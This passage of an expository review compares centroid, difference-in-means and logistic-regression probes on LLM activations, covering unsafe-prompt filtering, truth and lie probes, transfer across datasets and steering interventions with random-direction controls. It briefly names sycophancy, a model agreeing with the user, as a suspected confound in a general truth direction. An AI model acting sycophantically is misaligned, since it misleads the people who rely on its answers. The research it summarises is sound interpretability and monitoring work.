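| Scores used | New prompts from familiar benchmarks | All seven benchmarks, held out in turn | Three hard benchmarks, held out in turn |
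|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid | 0.883 | 0.874 | 0.837 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.942 | 0.874 | 0.789 |
| Trained boundary | 0.950 | 0.882 | 0.825 |
| All three | 0.955 | 0.898 | 0.821 |

The trained boundary is clearly better than the centroids on familiar benchmarks, but the centroids are slightly ahead, by 0.012, on the three hard held-out ones. Neither would make a good filter on the hard benchmarks. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of safe prompts, the centroids catch 37.5% of the unsafe ones and the trained boundary 33.8%.

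The result also varies by benchmark. Sim and Park report separate scores for two related methods, one that projects activations onto the difference-in-means direction at each layer and one that uses the trained boundary. The difference in means scored much higher on ToxicChat (0.877 vs. 0.799), slightly higher on PKU-SafeRLHF (0.906 vs. 0.900) and lower on BeaverTails (0.733 vs. 0.767). Its advantage on the hard benchmarks therefore comes almost entirely from ToxicChat. Both methods average 0.889 over all seven benchmarks.

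### How much separation each score keeps

Sim and Park's most striking figures are for the separation between classes. For each score, they divide the difference between the class means by the square root of the sum of the two class variances. If the scores in each class are normally distributed, Φ of this ratio is the AUROC. They average the ratio over the last third of the layers.

| | Training prompts | Hard held-out benchmarks | Share kept |
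|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid | 1.05 | 0.96 | 95% |
| Trained boundary | 2.80 | 0.85 | 31% |

(The shares are averages over 27 combinations of model and benchmark, so they differ slightly from the ratios of the other two columns.)

Comparing the retained shares, 95% and 31%, overstates the centroids' advantage. On the held-out benchmarks, the centroids' separation is 0.96 and the trained boundary's is 0.85, which would correspond to AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.80. The trained boundary retains a small share mainly because its training separation is so high, and Sim and Park measured that separation on the same prompts they had fitted the boundary to. Their supplement also gives figures for new prompts from the benchmarks used in training, on a scale that is larger by a factor of √2. After conversion, the trained boundary's separation on those prompts is 1.54, so about two thirds of its fall from 2.80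 to 0.85 is ordinary overfitting that occurs before the benchmark changes.

Overfitting is unsurprising because each probe had thousands of coordinates and only about 2,000 training prompts in the main test. Sim and Park also used a preset penalty, and Gao and colleagues showed how much tuning the penalty can improve logistic regression. With better tuning, the probes might well have matched the centroids on the hard benchmarks.

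The trained boundary still separates the classes less well on unfamiliar data. On the three hard benchmarks, its separation is 1.07 if its training data include other prompts from them and 0.85 if they don't. The centroids' AUROC is nearly the same in both cases, at 0.836 and 0.837. This comparison is rough, because the first figure seems to pool the three benchmarks and the second averages over them. Sim and Park studied only single prompts with two possible labels, so their result may not carry over to whole conversations or to categories with several levels.

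### When averaging transfers better

Suppose the mean of one coordinate differs by 2 between classes A and B, with a standard deviation of 1. A second coordinate averages 0.25 for texts that end with a full stop and −0.25 for the rest, with a standard deviation of 0.1. In the training data, every text of class A ends with a full stop and no text of class B does. In the new data, half the texts in each class end with one.

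The best linear rule for the training data gives the category a weight of 2 and the full stop a weight of 50. The nearest-centroid rule gives them weights of 2 and 0.5, so the full stop has little effect on its result.

If the full stop is replaced with a large but noisy cue, such as the source of the text, with averages of 5 and −5 and a standard deviation of 5, the best linear rule has weights of 2 and 0.4, while the nearest-centroid rule has weights of 2 and 10.

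| | Training data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Small, consistent cue: best linear rule | 99.6% | 51% |
| Small, consistent cue: nearest centroid | 86% | 84% |
| Large, noisy cue: best linear rule | 92% | 71% |
| Large, noisy cue: nearest centroid | 85% | 51% |

Averaging transfers better if the unreliable cues are small and consistent, and worse if they are large. The nearest-centroid rule's accuracy on the training data is almost the same in both cases, so a researcher can't use it to tell which case applies. The distance between the centroids has the same weakness. With the large cue, it falls from 10.2 in the training data to 2 in the new data, because most of it came from the source of the texts.

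Evidence from real models is mixed, as expected if both kinds of cue occur. When the style of medical questions changed, the performance of Mishra and colleagues' difference-in-means probe dropped less than that of logistic regression. But in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tried difference in means, Fisher's discriminant and logistic regression on five kinds of true and false statements, from definitions to facts about fictional worlds. They chose logistic regression because it transferred well from one kind to another.

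### Large distances in opposite directions

A centroid distance can be large in two datasets even if nothing learned from one applies to the other. Let d be the difference between the class centroids in the first dataset and d′ the difference in the second. Along the direction of d, the classes of the second dataset are

‖d′‖ cos θ

apart, where θ is the angle between d and d′. If the two differences are perpendicular, this gap is zero. If they are opposite, a classifier based on the first pair of centroids gets the second dataset backwards. The distances ‖d‖ and ‖d′‖ contain no information about the angle.

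Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found such a case in 2023. In *The Geometry of Truth*, they plotted LLaMA-2's activations for statements such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" along the directions of greatest variance. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements about which number is larger separated in the opposite direction from those about which number is smaller, but in the 70-billion-parameter model, both kinds of statement separated in the same direction.

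Ying and colleagues reversed a probe's scores by changing what counts as a lie. They told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that a false statement was what the user expected, and labeled the true statements as lies. A probe trained on these data reached an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements. Reversing its scores would give 0.72, so the probe had apparently learned whether a statement was literally true. Swapping the two labels doesn't change the distance between centroids, so that distance couldn't have revealed the reversal.

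Poor transfer doesn't prove that the datasets have no useful direction in common. A probe that Ying and colleagues trained on all their datasets together did well on each of them. They could also predict transfer almost perfectly by comparing the weights of two probes, w and v, through

w·Σv / √( (w·Σw)(v·Σv) )

where Σ is the covariance of the test data. This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC, while the ordinary cosine between the weights accounted for 56%. The formula is the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the test examples. Its success is therefore less surprising than it may seem, since a probe whose scores closely follow those of a good probe will also classify well.

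### Changing a model's answer

A direction can transfer well to new data even if the model doesn't use it. Marks and Tegmark tested both accuracy and use, and the probing methods ranked differently on each. They trained probes on simple statements about cities or numbers and tested them on other topics. The difference in means was less accurate than logistic regression in the 7-billion-parameter model, but about as accurate in the two larger models. Adding negated statements to the training data helped both methods. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model may also represent how closely two words are associated. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated whether a sentence says that Paris is in France or that it isn't, so a close association goes with truth in the affirmative statements and with falsehood in the negated ones.

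For the intervention, they gave the model a prompt with two statements about Spanish words, each marked TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third without a mark. They added a probe's direction to the activations at the end of the third statement, or subtracted it, and recorded how the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE" changed. An effect of 0 means no change, and an effect of 1 means the model treated false statements just like true ones, or the reverse.

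| Direction found from | Model | Logistic regression | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 13B | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.77 / 0.90 |
| Cities | 70B | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | 13B | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.85 / 0.97 |
| Cities and their negations | 70B | 0.61 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 13B | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.70 / 0.54 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 70B | 0.18 / 0.46 | 0.68 / 0.27 |

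The first number in each cell is for making false statements look true, and the second is for making true statements look false. The difference in means had the larger effect in 17 of 20 comparisons, counting two further training sets about numbers. The gap is large in the 13B model and mostly small in the 70B model.

Some of the gap may come from the length of the vector added to the model's activations. Marks and Tegmark scaled each probe's direction so that adding it to the average false statement gave the same probe output as the average true statement. For the difference in means, the scaled vector is d, the full difference between the centroids. For logistic regression, it is the projection of d onto the probe's weights. The projection's length is ‖d‖ times the cosine of the angle between d and the weights, so at 60 degrees it is half as long as d.

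Sadeghi and Becker found a similar result for truthfulness when they compared directions with equal side effects on unrelated text, so steering strength can't explain it. For sentiment, a direction between the best probe and the difference in means was 27 to 56% more effective than the difference in means. That gain disappeared in two of the three models, and shrank in the third, when they used the same kind of text to find the directions and to steer.

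Trained probes and differences between class centroids sometimes give nearly the same direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports cosines of 0.98 and 0.99 between logistic-regression and difference-in-means directions for compassion in two models.

For honesty, the cosine was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen. The 2026 paper attributes the lower figure to the greater overlap between the two classes in Qwen, which can lead logistic regression to turn its boundary away from the difference in means.

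The direction that classifies best can make a correct answer less likely relative to a wrong one. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised this margin by 0.05 on average, while a direction fitted to all kinds together lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, since 0.05 changes the odds by only about 5%. Ying and colleagues suspect that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

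### Separation that doesn't reach the output

A model can separate two classes very well and still answer at random. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, explain how this happens when a model has to answer with a label such as "positive" or "negative". The model multiplies its final activation h by an output vector for every word it knows, and the word with the highest result wins. With output vectors p and q for the two labels, it prefers the first label when

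(p − q)·h > 0

On average, the two classes therefore differ in this preference by (p − q)·(a − b), where a and b are their centroids. If a − b is perpendicular to p − q, the average preference is the same for both classes, however far apart the centroids are. A trained probe can pick the direction that best separates the classes, but the model's output vectors, p and q, are fixed. Yang and colleagues prove that the model's accuracy can't exceed that of the best linear rule. It can match that rule if p − q points along the best direction and no other word scores highest.

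In Llama-2-70B, a logistic regression separated the classes almost equally well whether the prompt contained eight solved examples or none, although the model's own accuracy differed by 80%. The examples mainly helped by aligning the separation with the output vectors, which happened in the middle and later layers, after separability had stopped rising.

Yang and colleagues then switched off some of the model's attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention in each layer. Induction heads copy information from earlier examples, including their labels. Without the top 10% of these heads, accuracy fell from 80.57% to 2.50%. Separability stayed largely intact, so a researcher using only probes would have missed almost the entire failure. Accuracy can fall below chance because the model may answer with an unrelated word. Switching off the same number of random heads left accuracy at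 79.13%.

One of their measures adapts the centroid difference to this problem by projecting a − b onto p − q and dividing by the variance of the activations along that direction. It therefore counts only separation that the output can reflect. The measure works best near the final layer and for categories that the model outputs as a single word. At earlier layers, a projection of zero does not rule out an effect on the output, because later layers can still move the difference into the output direction.

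### What an intervention has to measure

Showing that a model uses a direction requires changing the activations and measuring the model's outputs, such as the probabilities of its answers or the text it writes. The steering test in the Bloom's taxonomy study is weak because it relies on a probe's reading of the changed activations instead. High separation doesn't show that the model uses a direction either, since Henry found the strongest causal effects outside the layers where separation peaks.

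A push along a direction can also change the model's answer for a simpler reason than the category. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that a push along a truth direction favoured the same answer on every trial, so the model was more likely to be right when that answer was true and less likely when it was false. Marks and Tegmark's test does not rule out a similar problem, because a direction that only makes the word "TRUE" more likely would have an effect both when added and when subtracted. A direction they found from likely and unlikely text, without any truth labels, had effects of up to 0.70, which adds to this doubt. Asking the same question in a form where the true answer is "no" would help separate a change in judgement from a preference for a word.

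Random directions are another necessary control, because steering a model strongly enough in any direction changes its answers. Sadeghi and Becker steered LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma towards "I don't know" on factual questions. Where the models had given inconsistent wrong answers, the share of "I don't know" responses rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points respectively. Random directions with the same side effect raised it by only 7, 9 and 1 points, so the chosen direction had an effect of its own.

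They also looked at wrong answers for which at least one of five further attempts was correct. Steering corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of these, while random directions corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. The corrections are therefore weak evidence that steering helped the models recall facts.
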